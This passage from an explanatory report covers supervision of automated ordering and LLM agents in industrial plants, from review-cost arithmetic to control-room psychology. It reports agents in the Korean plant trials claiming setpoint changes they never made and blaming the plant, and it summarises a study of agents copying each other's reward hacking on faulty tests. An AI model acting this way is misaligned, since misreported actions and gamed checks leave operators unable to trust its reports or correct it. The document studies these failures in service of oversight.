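A simple calculation can help to decide which orders a person should approve in advance. Let p be the share of the software's orders that contain an error, L the loss from each error, d the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and c the cost of one review. On average, reviewing an order prevents a loss of d × p × L, so it pays when

d × p × L > c

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an error costs €5,000, a reviewer catches half of the errors, and each review takes €20 worth of a planner's time. If 2 per cent of orders are wrong, a review prevents an average loss of 0.5 × 0.02 × €5,000 = €50, but if only 0.5 per cent are wrong, it prevents €12.50, which is less than the review costs. The break-even error rate is 0.8 per cent.

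Rearranging the formula gives an approval limit. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, review pays only when a mistake would cost more than 20 ÷ (0.5 × 0.005) = €8,000. The limit applies to the possible loss, which may have little to do with the order's price, so an order for a €30 seal is worth a planner's review if a factory would stop without it.

Reviewers can also spoil correct orders. Suppose they do this to 5 per cent of them, at an average cost of €1,000 each. In the case with a 2 per cent error rate, that loses a further 0.05 × 0.98 × €1,000 = €49 per order, which turns the review's apparent net gain of €30 into a net loss of €19. The car-parts buyers' reviews had roughly this effect for older products.

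The share of errors that reviewers catch, d, may also fall as the software improves, because people who rarely see an error tend to look less carefully. If the error rate drops from 2 to 1 per cent and reviewers still catch half, a review prevents an average loss of €25 and is still worth its cost. If they catch only 30 per cent, it prevents a loss of €15 and no longer pays for itself. Before abolishing the check, the company could measure d by adding some deliberately wrong orders to the queue. This might also lead reviewers to catch more errors.

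Rare large losses are harder to allow for because they may not appear in the company's records. Suppose that one error in a hundred costs €2 million instead of €5,000. The average loss per error is then about €25,000, and review saves more than it costs even when only 0.5 per cent of orders are wrong. But a company checking 1,000 past orders at that error rate would have a 95 per cent chance of finding no €2 million error. It would then estimate L at €5,000 and stop reviewing. A fixed cap on order size is a better defence here because it does not require an estimate of how often such errors happen.

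Errors can also occur together. An average error rate of 0.5 per cent might mean that five orders in every thousand are wrong each day, or that on one day in 200 a faulty data feed spoils all 1,000 orders, at a cost of €5 million. Reviewing orders one at a time looks equally unprofitable in both cases, but in the second a planner could probably see from the day's total alone that something was wrong. If checking the total each day costs €20 and has an even chance of revealing the fault, it prevents an average daily loss of 0.5 × 0.005 × €5,000,000 = €12,500. A company that stops approving individual orders should therefore still have somebody check the daily totals.

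### How Alibaba widened automatic ordering

Alibaba has used reinforcement learning to order some of its stock since 2020. The early version needed a separate model for each group of similar products and a dedicated team of scientists to maintain them, so much of the range stayed on simpler software. Xie and colleagues describe a newer system, DeepStock, that uses one model for all products. It learns a target stock level and orders enough to reach it, as in the simple rule above.

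| Date | Products under DeepStock | What Alibaba measured |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10% of imported products | Stock stayed 9.5 days less, compared with the change in the other 90% |
| April 2025 | All imported and 87% of domestic products | Stock stayed 1 day less (imported) or 2 days less (domestic) than in a simulation of the old software |
| October 2025 | All products, in over a million combinations of product and warehouse | In July and August, imported stock had stayed 20% less time than a year earlier |

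In the pilot, products also sold out slightly less often. In the later stages, Alibaba found no noticeable change in how often they sold out, so it was holding less stock without worsening service. It estimated that it had cut its inventory by 350 million yuan, which would save 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs. Columbia Business School, where one of the authors works, converts these sums to about $50 million and $1.8 million.

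The pilot's large result deserves some caution because Alibaba had picked those products for doing badly, and products at their worst tend to improve whatever the company does. The much smaller gains after the full rollout are probably a better guide. The comparison behind the final step was the weakest, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge, since many things could have changed between the two summers. But it covered a period in which Alibaba retrained the model. The company aims to do this about every six weeks, so it needs evidence that the gains last through retraining.

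An automatic system of some kind already ordered the products, so the rollout also transferred authority from one program to another. The account of the rollout omits who approved each step and which orders planners still review.

Columbia describes the built-in inventory logic as a constraint on the AI. Xie and colleagues explain more precisely that the structure makes sensible orders easier to learn, but that the network could in principle learn to get around it. The structure therefore makes bad orders less likely but does not rule any out, so a retailer that wants a guarantee against an enormous order still needs a separate cap.

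### Language-model agents that place orders

DeepStock is trained for one job, but researchers have also tested general-purpose language models as planners, mostly in the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how much beer to order from the next one up the chain. Deliveries take weeks, and only the retailer sees customer demand. Players tend to forget the beer already on its way and order too much, so a small change in customer demand becomes a much larger swing in orders at the factory, known as the bullwhip effect.

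Language models make some of the same mistakes. The agents in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) made short-sighted decisions that contributed to the bullwhip effect, though their decisions were more stable than people's. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) cites earlier findings that such agents fail to count all the stock in transit, and other work in which agents that could negotiate with each other reduced the swings.

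*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed results on reliability. Long and colleagues gave each of the game's four roles to a language model and compared the total cost with that of more than 100 students who had played at Georgia Tech. The best set-up cut costs by up to 80 per cent. The paper cites earlier studies in which students and professionals played about equally well. A large company would still want a comparison with its existing ordering software.

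They then ran the same 25-week game 30 times, with identical demand and instructions.

| Model, without extra help | Average cost | Worst run | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

For two of the models, the worst run cost more than twice the average. Long and colleagues call the underlying problem "agent bullwhip". The retailer's orders barely varied between runs, but the variation grew at each stage up the chain. It also grew over time, because an odd order in week 3 changes the company's stock in week 6, and with it the problem the model has to solve. A company that found such an agent steady in a month-long trial could not assume that it would stay steady.

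A common remedy is to ask the model the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and 100 answers, and the variation remained. They conclude that the models lack a stable policy for managing stock, so extra answers repeat the same faulty reasoning. Correlated errors like these distort the approval threshold. If a company uses a second copy of a model to approve the first copy's orders, the second copy may have a very low d.

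A fixed budget, which kept agents from ordering more than they could pay for, worked better. It cut costs by 25 per cent with GPT-5 mini and 41 per cent with Llama 4 Maverick, mainly by stopping panic buying after a shortage. Further training on simulated supply chains improved reliability most, but it requires access to the model and cost data for the whole chain, which separate companies may not share.

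Telling every agent the current customer demand cut costs with all the models tested. But when the agents also received five weeks of history and an analysis of it, the more advanced models did worse than with the current figure alone. A company should therefore test the effect of giving an agent more data, even if the agent's authority stays the same.

Developers have since released stronger models than the three in the table. Long and colleagues found that choosing a better model mattered more than any other measure, so a newer one might well score better on cost. It would still need testing over many runs, since a low average cost can hide an expensive failure in one run.

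Published evidence from real companies is much thinner. Long and colleagues observe that most uses of language models in supply chains have so far been narrow, with one model doing one task such as forecasting. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) cites Pactum AI, whose agents negotiate with many of Walmart's smaller suppliers, but does not give error rates or losses. These negotiations are a sensible place to begin under the approval threshold, because each contract is small compared with the cost of a person's time.

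### A score for an agent's autonomy

Trumpler and colleagues want companies to measure how independently an agent works, so that they can set a permitted range and notice when the agent leaves it. Their framework divides the work into tasks and counts two things. The initiative rate is the share of tasks that the agent created for itself instead of receiving from someone else. The consultation rate is the share on which it asked for advice or approval. The autonomy score combines them:

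score = w₁ × initiative rate + w₂ × (1 − consultation rate)

The company chooses the weights w₁ and w₂, which add up to 1. If an agent created 6 of its 10 tasks and consulted someone on 2, equal weights give it a score of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7.

Software can calculate the score from a log, but the score counts every task equally. An agent that asks permission for nine paper clip orders and then signs a €2 million contract without asking has a consultation rate of 90 per cent, so it looks closely supervised. A company would have to calculate separate scores for tasks with large and small possible losses.

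Trumpler and colleagues tested the framework only in the Beer Game, using 240 simulated runs. They wrote five sets of instructions based on Feng and colleagues' user roles, which range from operator to observer, and gave them to one agent in the chain at a time. Higher autonomy scores were associated with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer, while the results for the factory and the wholesaler were not individually statistically significant. The researchers suggest that agents further from the customer may benefit from more autonomy.

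The experiment gives limited support for that conclusion. The "user" whom the agents consulted was a line of code that approved every request, so the test could not show whether human oversight prevents mistakes. Each game also lasted only 10 weeks, and an order took at least four to arrive, so nearly half of the agents' ordering decisions could not bring in any beer before the game ended. The retailer filled only 29 per cent of demand on average, although its instructions set a target of at least 95 per cent.

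Trumpler and colleagues call for trials in real companies and stress that the score measures how decisions are shared, not how good they are. The score may be more useful for detecting changes. If an agent's consultation rate drops after a software update, the company can check whether it has stopped referring certain orders to a planner.

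## Language-model agents in industrial plants

General-purpose language models, like those that played the Beer Game, can also work in a plant if a company connects them to its sensors, manuals and control system. Such an agent is very different from the controller ENEOS has used for more than four years, which can only set two valves.

A language-model agent takes instructions in ordinary language, such as "raise the chamber temperature by 0.6°C", and works out how to follow them. It acts through tools, which are functions provided by other software that let it, for example, fetch a sensor's history, search the maintenance records or send a new setpoint. Developers usually build some randomness into a language model, so the same alarm might lead to different advice on two nights. Engineers cannot list everything such an agent might do, as they can for a controller with two outputs.

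Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* that language-model agents are most useful for faults that have no written procedure. Operators currently have to piece together a response to these faults from alarms, diagrams and manuals. They advise against using a language model where a fixed rule already covers the problem or where the plant must react within milliseconds. They also consider language models unsuitable as direct controllers, because a model may invent a component name or ignore a valve's limits.

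### From a failed pump to a command

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) tested language-model agents on a simulated chemical plant with a reactor and a distillation column. Conventional controllers run the plant, and 11 interlocks protect it. One of the simpler faults shows how an agent's request becomes an action. A pump returns condensed liquid to the top of the column to help separate the product. When the pump fails, someone has to start the spare beside it.

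1. Monitoring software compares 42 readings with normal operation every half-minute. It confirms a fault after three abnormal results in a row, which took two minutes when Vyas and Mercangöz tested this failure.
2. Diagnostic software ranks the likely causes and looks up the equipment, alarms and possible remedies connected with them in a database that describes the plant.
3. The language model receives this information and proposes up to three commands, with its reasons. Here it should propose starting the spare pump.
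4. Checking software rejects any command that does not exist or that asks for a setpoint outside the allowed range. A stricter version also checks that the plant's records contain the evidence the model cites, that the proposal identifies the hazard, and that the agent has authority for the action and has followed the required procedure.
5. In a plant with a human in the loop, an operator would now approve or reject the proposal. OperAItor has no such step and sends any command that passes the check.
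6. The conventional control system starts the pump, and the ordinary controllers bring the column back to its setpoints. Interlocks can overrule the command, and the agent cannot change or bypass them.

The tutorial by Vyas and colleagues sets the principle that the language model "never holds execution authority", but this does not guarantee human control. In OperAItor, the checking software has the right to approve actions, so the people who write its rules decide in advance what the agent may do. Those rules are still hard to compare between suppliers. *ADMITBench* (2026) proposes a common format for judging such proposals, but its first release covers only two example profiles.

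An operator asked to approve the proposal at step 5 would have little time. If nobody acts, an interlock stops the plant about seven minutes after the pump fails, and detection takes two of those minutes. With the fastest of the four models in the main comparison and the stricter rules, a decision took 28 seconds on average, which would leave the operator a little over four minutes to read and approve the proposal. With one of the slower models and a different check, the average was 405 seconds, so the plant would have stopped before the operator saw a proposal. The experiment did not penalise slow decisions, because Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated clock while the software was deciding. A real plant needs a deadline. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) presents a design with one, which hands control to a safety fallback if the agents find no acceptable plan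 in time.

### How well the checks worked

Vyas and Mercangöz tested the plant in 20 scenarios, each with one, two or three faults. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them. They then tried four language models, each with five kinds of check, all of which included the basic test that a command exists and is within range.

| Plant stops in 20 scenarios | Basic test only | Second opinion from the same model | Forecast on a simulator | Stricter rules | Stricter rules and forecast |
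|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The agents prevented most of the stops, but the effect of each check depended on the model. The stricter rules nearly halved the stops with Llama, the smallest of the three open models, and made no difference with Mistral. A second opinion made Llama's results worse, perhaps because a model reviewing its own proposal tends to repeat its mistakes. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops could be due to chance.

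Almost every combination failed in the same seven scenarios, which is why so many cells contain a seven. In four of these, the column had lost most of its cooling, and none of the single actions that Vyas and Mercangöz examined could have kept it within its limits. The right response was to call for help or shut down in an orderly way. By contrast, many plants could start a spare pump with a simple automatic rule, so success in handling a failed pump is weak evidence that they need a language model.

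An agent's intervention can also be worse than no intervention. In one scenario, the drum that collects the condensed liquid began to leak. GPT-5 nano, with only the basic test in place, lowered the drum's target level. The command was valid and within range, but it made the control system draw out more liquid, and the plant stopped 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes without the agent. When given a simulator forecast, the agent cut production instead and kept the plant running until the leak ended. However, that forecast came from an exact copy of the simulated plant, and no real plant can be modeled perfectly.

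All four models are small, and larger ones may choose better. In several further trials, however, both GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini kept proposing to pump more liquid out of the drum while it was running dry, even though they had the relevant readings.

### An agent on real equipment

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language models change setpoints on a real plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant, which several research groups use every day, supplies a test chamber with the very dry air that industrial dry rooms require. The equipment is commercial, but a mistake in a test chamber is likely to do less harm than one in a column containing butadiene.

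In each run, the agent received a goal, such as raising the chamber temperature by 0.6°C. It could change only one setpoint, but it did not know which one. Every command went through a separate safety layer, a program that the agent could not alter, but nobody approved commands individually. The layer checked whether the setpoint was allowed in that run, whether the new value was within range, and whether a person had changed anything recently. It also limited the size of each step, the total change and the time between changes.

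The agents reached the target in 12 of 14 runs. They sent 61 commands to the safety layer, which refused 25 of them. Nine would have exceeded the limit on total change, one was too large a step, and 15 were for a setpoint that the agent was not allowed to change. Many of those 15 were reasonable. Eleven were for the chilled-water setpoint, which, according to the plant's own notes, should be adjusted together with the supply-air temperature. Unlike a controller trained for two valves, which cannot operate a third, a language-model agent may try anything that seems connected with its goal, so its limits have to cover equipment that nobody expected it to use.

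More troublingly, agents in at least four of the 14 runs reported setpoint changes they had not made. One agent reported five changes during 3 hours and 10 minutes in which it sent no commands. For four of them, it gave values it said it had read back from the plant. It twice saw that the setpoint had not moved and blamed the plant.

The safety layer could not help here because it only refuses bad commands, and the problem was a missing command. An operator who relied on the agent's messages would have thought that it was working. Supervisors need to see the setpoints and commands in the control system's records and check the agent's account against them. How much checking it needs depends on the model. In each run by GLM-5.2, a large open model, between 24 and 68 per cent of the factual claims had no support in the evidence available to the model at the time. For gpt-5.6-sol, which read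 the plant's data before every answer, the range was 4 to 19 per cent.

### What plants allow in 2026

The Korean runs were an experiment, and commercial plants appear to be more cautious. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) describes established and potential uses of AI. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote this guidance with eight other security and law-enforcement agencies from seven countries. The guidance sorts the uses by the Purdue model, a widely used scheme that arranges a company's equipment and computers in layers.

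| Purdue level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors, valves and motors | Supplying data to train predictive models |
| 1: Local controllers | Automatic controllers for one process or line | Small trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2: Local supervision | The DCS and the operators' screens | Spotting early signs of equipment trouble and alerting operators |
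| 3: Site-wide supervision | Production management and data archives | Predicting maintenance needs and recommending actions to operators |
| 4 and 5: Business networks | Ordinary company computing | Language models and agents that improve workflows; analysis of plant data alongside business data |

According to the guidance, companies typically use predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. An agent on the business network is well placed for the less risky permissions, such as reading exported data, suggesting a diagnosis or drafting a work order, because a technician still decides whether to do the work. To change a setpoint, the agent needs a connection to level 2.

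CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI without giving it lasting access to the plant. An agent with this one-way connection can only advise, however good its record is. Widening its authority would mean changing the network as well as the rules, which gives the security team a say in the decision.

There is less evidence for language-model agents with wider permissions. The Korean plant has its own language-model assistant, and Joo and Kim tested models on reading its display and diagnosing past incidents. Their evidence on setpoint changes comes from 14 short runs with restricted access. OperAItor's agents also changed setpoints, but only in simulation. Both projects left moment-to-moment valve control to conventional controllers.

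Forecasts and surveys suggest more enthusiasm. MIT Technology Review Insights' *Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (2026) is sponsored content, produced with the industrial software company AVEVA and not by the magazine's journalists. It cites a 2026 Manufacturing Leadership Council survey in which 66 per cent of manufacturers said they were using or planned to use AI agents in their operations, and 40 per cent expected some degree of factory autonomy by 2030. The 66 per cent figure includes companies that only plan to use agents, and it does not distinguish agents that write reports from agents that change setpoints.

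AVEVA's own forecast is more modest. Its chief product officer, Rob McGreevy, expects agents mostly to advise for the foreseeable future and to act with full autonomy only in narrow, highly repetitive tasks. AVEVA sells this software, so it has little commercial reason to understate how soon customers will give agents more autonomy.

Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026. Nearly all described a human in the loop as the current default, and many expected supervision to loosen eventually to a human on the loop. Most were talking about software development, in fields such as banking, telecoms and government, where a reviewer can reject faulty code before anyone uses it. A consultant on underwater vehicles for the energy industry expected machines to follow the same path, and wanted people kept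 in the loop at first, then gradually released as confidence grew.

### Limits on active control

The nine agencies are more cautious about that approach. They advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because a problem can grow before operators become aware of it. They go further on language models, writing that these "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. The guidance is not legally binding, and "limit" still lets an owner allow some control without approval. But after an accident, a company would find it awkward to explain why it had ignored advice from its own government's security agency.

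Owners should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's performance or safety falls below an acceptable level. CISA and its partners leave each owner to choose the values. Joo and Kim used one such threshold in their runs: five refused commands in a row ended a run and returned the setpoint to its starting value. This stopped an agent that kept requesting changes after it had used up its allowance. It would not have stopped the agent that reported imaginary changes, because that agent sent no commands for the layer to refuse. A second threshold could switch the agent off if the setpoints it reports differ from the real ones.

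Switching off an AI agent helps only if something else can run the process. The agencies warn that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. ENEOS also faces this risk with its two valves.

The tutorial by Vyas and colleagues also recommends that logs identify the AI separately from people and ordinary machines. If an agent uses an operator's login, a bad setpoint change by the agent will look like the operator's mistake. The tutorial recommends recording the information that the agent retrieved, the verdict of the check and the result as well, so that an investigator could see whether the model, the database or the rules were at fault.

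The agencies state that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to a hazard, but they do not specify which humans. They ask owners to agree on roles with the AI's maker, the equipment supplier and any contractor that connects the two, clearly enough to avoid confusion after an incident. Otherwise, an operator who takes four minutes to approve a proposal based on a software diagnosis could be held responsible for everyone else's work.

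### Autonomy that agents earn

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers, government institutes and academics, agreed on recommendations for AI agents in general after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They consider it impossible for people to approve every step of a long task, and recommend requiring approval at points chosen for the risk and reversibility of the action. Organisations can relax these requirements and give an agent more autonomy as it demonstrates reliability.

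Both documents would keep people involved in critical actions. The main difference is that the Singapore approach treats a year of good results as a reason to require fewer approvals, while the nine agencies describe no such route for active control. The agencies treat human involvement as a lasting safeguard that also keeps operators in practice. Their caution suits physical equipment better, because an overheated reactor cannot be restored the way an office file often can.

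Neither document specifies how long a record must be. An agent that handles faults would build one slowly, because serious faults are rare. If a plant has ten a year and the agent proposes the right action in all 30 over three years, a 95 per cent bound of the kind applied to a clean record at ENEOS would still allow a wrong proposal in nearly one fault in ten. The ENEOS controller gathered evidence much faster because it did the same job all day. Thousands of routine approvals would not make up for the lack of evidence on faults, since they involve different decisions and operators may have given many of them out of habit.

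A company could gather cases more quickly on a simulator, as Vyas and Mercangöz did. It could also widen an agent's authority only for actions that come up often and are easy to reverse, such as a small setpoint change in steady operation, and keep requiring human approval during faults.

### Whether the record survives a change

An agent's track record is evidence about a particular model with particular instructions, tools and checks. Suppliers replace language models far more often than plants replace valves, and a company that uses a model over the internet may not learn that the supplier has changed it. The tutorial by Vyas and colleagues recommends keeping the model version fixed and logging it with every decision. At each update, the company should replay a set of recorded faults and accept the new version only if the checking software approves the proposals it makes.

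This is a sensible minimum, but it relies on the check working as well with the new model as with the old one. OperAItor gives reason to doubt that, because the stricter rules cut Llama's stops from 13 to 7 while Qwen's rose from 7 to 8. It would be safer to also run the new model's commands on a simulator and see whether the plant keeps running. Neither test covers faults missing from the set.

Results can change even if the model stays the same. When GPT-5 nano gave a second opinion on its own proposals, the simulated plant stopped 11 times under one procedure and 6 times under another. The procedures differed in when the agent was consulted, how faults were diagnosed and how rejections were explained. Single runs cannot show which difference mattered or how much was luck, but a company that made such a change could not assume that its old results still held.

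Giving an agent a new tool can make it perform worse. Joo and Kim supplied knowledge about their plant either as text in the model's instructions or through lookup tools. GLM-5.2 scored about the same both ways, 0.89 with the text and 0.91 with the tools. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.74 with the text but 0.41 with the tools, where it gave no answer in 13 of 27 trials.

Agents may also ignore a tool. In one part of the test, the models could search the plant's operating journal, where staff had recorded lessons from earlier incidents, but did so in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials. Scores rose when the researchers put the relevant lesson in the instructions. An agent may therefore repeat a mistake that engineers have already written up if they rely on it to find the report.

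An agent should be tested again when its authority is widened. In an interview, an underwater-vehicle consultant told Bosch and colleagues about engineers who gave a vehicle more autonomy without first repeating its controlled tests. The $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle, and its emergency cut-off stopped it. The engineers had treated success at a narrower task as proof that the vehicle was ready for a wider one. The interview does not establish whether a language model was involved.

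Contact with other agents is harder to test for, because the agent itself has not changed. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether agents copy one another's cheating. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty, so that correct code failed it. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

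When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94 per cent of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

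It is uncertain how far the results apply to industrial plants, because all the tasks were programming problems and Vaid inserted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But plants do have the conditions for something similar. Rules like OperAItor's require an agent to state that it has carried out steps such as verifying a sensor. If the check accepts this statement without confirming it, other agents that can read the accepted proposals could learn that the statement alone is enough. An agent that was honest for a year while working alone might then stop verifying sensors soon after joining a team.

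Vaid recommends evaluating models while they can see other agents' graded work, and a plant could do the same before adding an agent to a group. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. When agents could see one cheat, 61 of 80 cheated if nobody objected, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. Restarting an agent may help as well. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent, not far above the 32 per cent among agents that had started with an empty record.

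## Experiments on people who supervise automation

Approval screens, emergency buttons and manual fallbacks all depend on a person noticing that something is wrong and knowing what to do. Psychologists tested how well people do this long before companies had AI agents to supervise. They mostly used simulators, where they could make the automation fail and count how many people noticed.

### What automation leaves for people to do

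Much of this research builds on an argument in *Ironies of Automation*. Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers often automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, yet leave those operators every task the designers do not know how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails. The operators therefore get the rarest and hardest cases, without the daily practice that would help with them.

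Bainbridge described how operators' manual skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with few adjustments, and it settles quickly, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around the target. After a year of watching a boiler, an expert may control it like a beginner, and then cannot easily tell whether a swinging water level comes from a fault or from their own clumsy corrections.

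Operators also need to know what the process has been doing recently. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over from a failed controller has no time to do this and has to act on what the screen shows at that moment.

Watching for failures is also hard because a person cannot check an automatic controller's decisions as it makes them. Companies install these controllers because they decide faster than a person and take more into account. In the Trane trials, the cooling agent compared up to 100,000 combinations every five minutes, too many for anyone to follow. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and a good controller may keep them looking acceptable while a fault develops. If a boiler drum has a slow leak, the controller opens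 the valve a little further each hour and the water level stays normal. The operator sees nothing unusual until the valve reaches its limit and the level drops.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators so rarely have to intervene. She reached this conclusion mainly by reasoning, supported by only a few measurements from other people's work. Later experiments examined three separate problems.

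| Problem | What goes wrong | At the boiler |
|---|---|---|
| Automation complacency | The supervisor stops checking a system that has usually worked | The operator is busy with another unit and does not see the agent let the water level fall |
| Automation bias | The supervisor follows the system's advice, or takes its silence as good news, despite evidence against it | The agent blames a low reading on a faulty meter, and the operator agrees although other readings show the drum emptying |
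| Loss of skill | The supervisor can no longer do the job well by hand | The operator notices the failure and takes over, but makes the level swing |

### Failures that busy people miss

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants were supposed to catch.

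For some participants, the automated routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing malfunctions it had missed. Since the constant groups included one with low reliability, the routine's consistency seems to have mattered as well as its quality, because people got used to working with it and stopped looking for malfunctions it might miss.

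When the participants' only task was to watch the systems, they caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. The sessions lasted only 30 minutes, so they did not test the limit Bainbridge had cited, from research in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a source on which little happened for more than about half an hour. But they showed that people can stop noticing failures much sooner than that if they have something else to do.

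Industrial supervisors nearly always have other work to do. The fan-out formula for haul trucks includes the minutes a controller spends on each truck but not the attention that the other trucks take away from it. A company cannot expect experience to solve this problem. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

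### Looking at the evidence and following the wrong advice

An operator who has to approve each of an agent's proposals cannot forget about the agent, but may still approve a bad proposal. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested this with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system automatically kept oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, the participant had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair took.

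The researchers trained 56 engineering students for half a day and divided them into four groups of 14. One group worked entirely by hand. The other three had software that diagnosed each fault, but the amount it did after the diagnosis varied by group. These three groups first worked manually, then used their software for two hours. It diagnosed the first 18 faults correctly and misdiagnosed one near the end. Afterward, all four groups worked manually.

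| What the software did | Average time to identify a fault | Average time oxygen was out of range | People who made the wrong diagnosis on the last fault | Manual control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (manual group) | Slower than with software | Longer than with software | 1 of 14 | Better than at the start |
| Gave a diagnosis | 28.3 seconds | 142.5 seconds | 6 of 14 | Better than at the start |
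| Gave a diagnosis and listed what to do | 28.5 seconds | 137.6 seconds | 7 of 14 | Better than at the start |
| Gave both, and acted once the person agreed | 20.9 seconds | 103.1 seconds | 5 of 14 | Slightly worse than at the start |

When the software was right, people using it found the correct cause of almost every fault, compared with 91 per cent in the manual group, and reported less workload. But when it was wrong, 18 of the 42 people using it ordered the repair it suggested, even though the researchers had warned them that it was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis.

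Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The people who caught the mistake slowed down sharply when the numbers did not fit, while all 18 who followed the bad advice went through the readings at their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues compare this to looking at something without seeing it.

That finding is a problem for any company that keeps a log of approvals as proof of oversight. The log can show that an operator opened the drum-level trend before approving a command, but not that the operator took it in. Time spent on each screen would be slightly better evidence, though a fast reader and an inattentive one may leave similar records.

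In a follow-up with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a participant had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and asked what they had seen. Of those who erred, some had not finished checking, some had looked at the information without taking it in, and some could report the contradictory readings but had trusted the software anyway. A shorter checklist might help people who give up halfway, but not those who see the contradiction and dismiss it.

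The first experiment also gives a rough idea of when such software is worth having. Let q be the share of faults that it diagnoses wrongly. Since its users were right almost every time that it was right, and 57 per cent of the time when it was wrong,

share diagnosed correctly = (1 − q) × 100% + q × 57%

The manual group was right 91 per cent of the time, so people using the software do better overall unless it is wrong more than about one time in five. If it is wrong once in a hundred, they get 99.6 per cent right. This calculation assumes that all mistakes cost the same, and it is based on a single wrong diagnosis per person. It still shows why a company could see better results after introducing an agent while its operators became worse at catching the agent's errors. People with a good agent make few mistakes, but whereas the mistakes of people working by hand are scattered, nearly all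 of theirs come when the agent is wrong and the company is relying on them to notice.

Professionals make the same kind of error as students in a two-day experiment, who have less knowledge and less at stake than plant operators. Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study in which pilots had to respond to ice on the wings or the tail. Software that diagnosed the problem helped when it was correct, but when it was wrong the pilots did worse than with no software. They did even worse if the software also recommended a response, which they followed even though they could feel the aircraft behaving in a way that contradicted it.

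The largest body of controlled research is in medicine. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) gathered this research for nuclear safety specialists, who are starting to use AI to review technical evidence. In one randomised study of American clinicians, accurate AI advice raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Across several other studies, clinicians changed a correct answer to an incorrect one after automated advice in 6 to 11 per cent of cases. Experts were also misled, though less than novices.

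Stein acknowledges that there is little direct evidence yet from nuclear review. Reviewers there have months instead of seconds to decide, which should give them time to think for themselves, but in that time they may also learn that the AI is usually right and that checking it is tedious. A planner reviewing automated orders is in much the same position.

### Losing the skill to take over

The last column of the table above measures the change in manual performance rather than attention. The people whose software had carried out the corrective actions were slightly worse at keeping the oxygen in range when they returned to manual work than they had been at the start. The groups that had software but carried out the actions themselves improved about as much as people who had worked by hand throughout.

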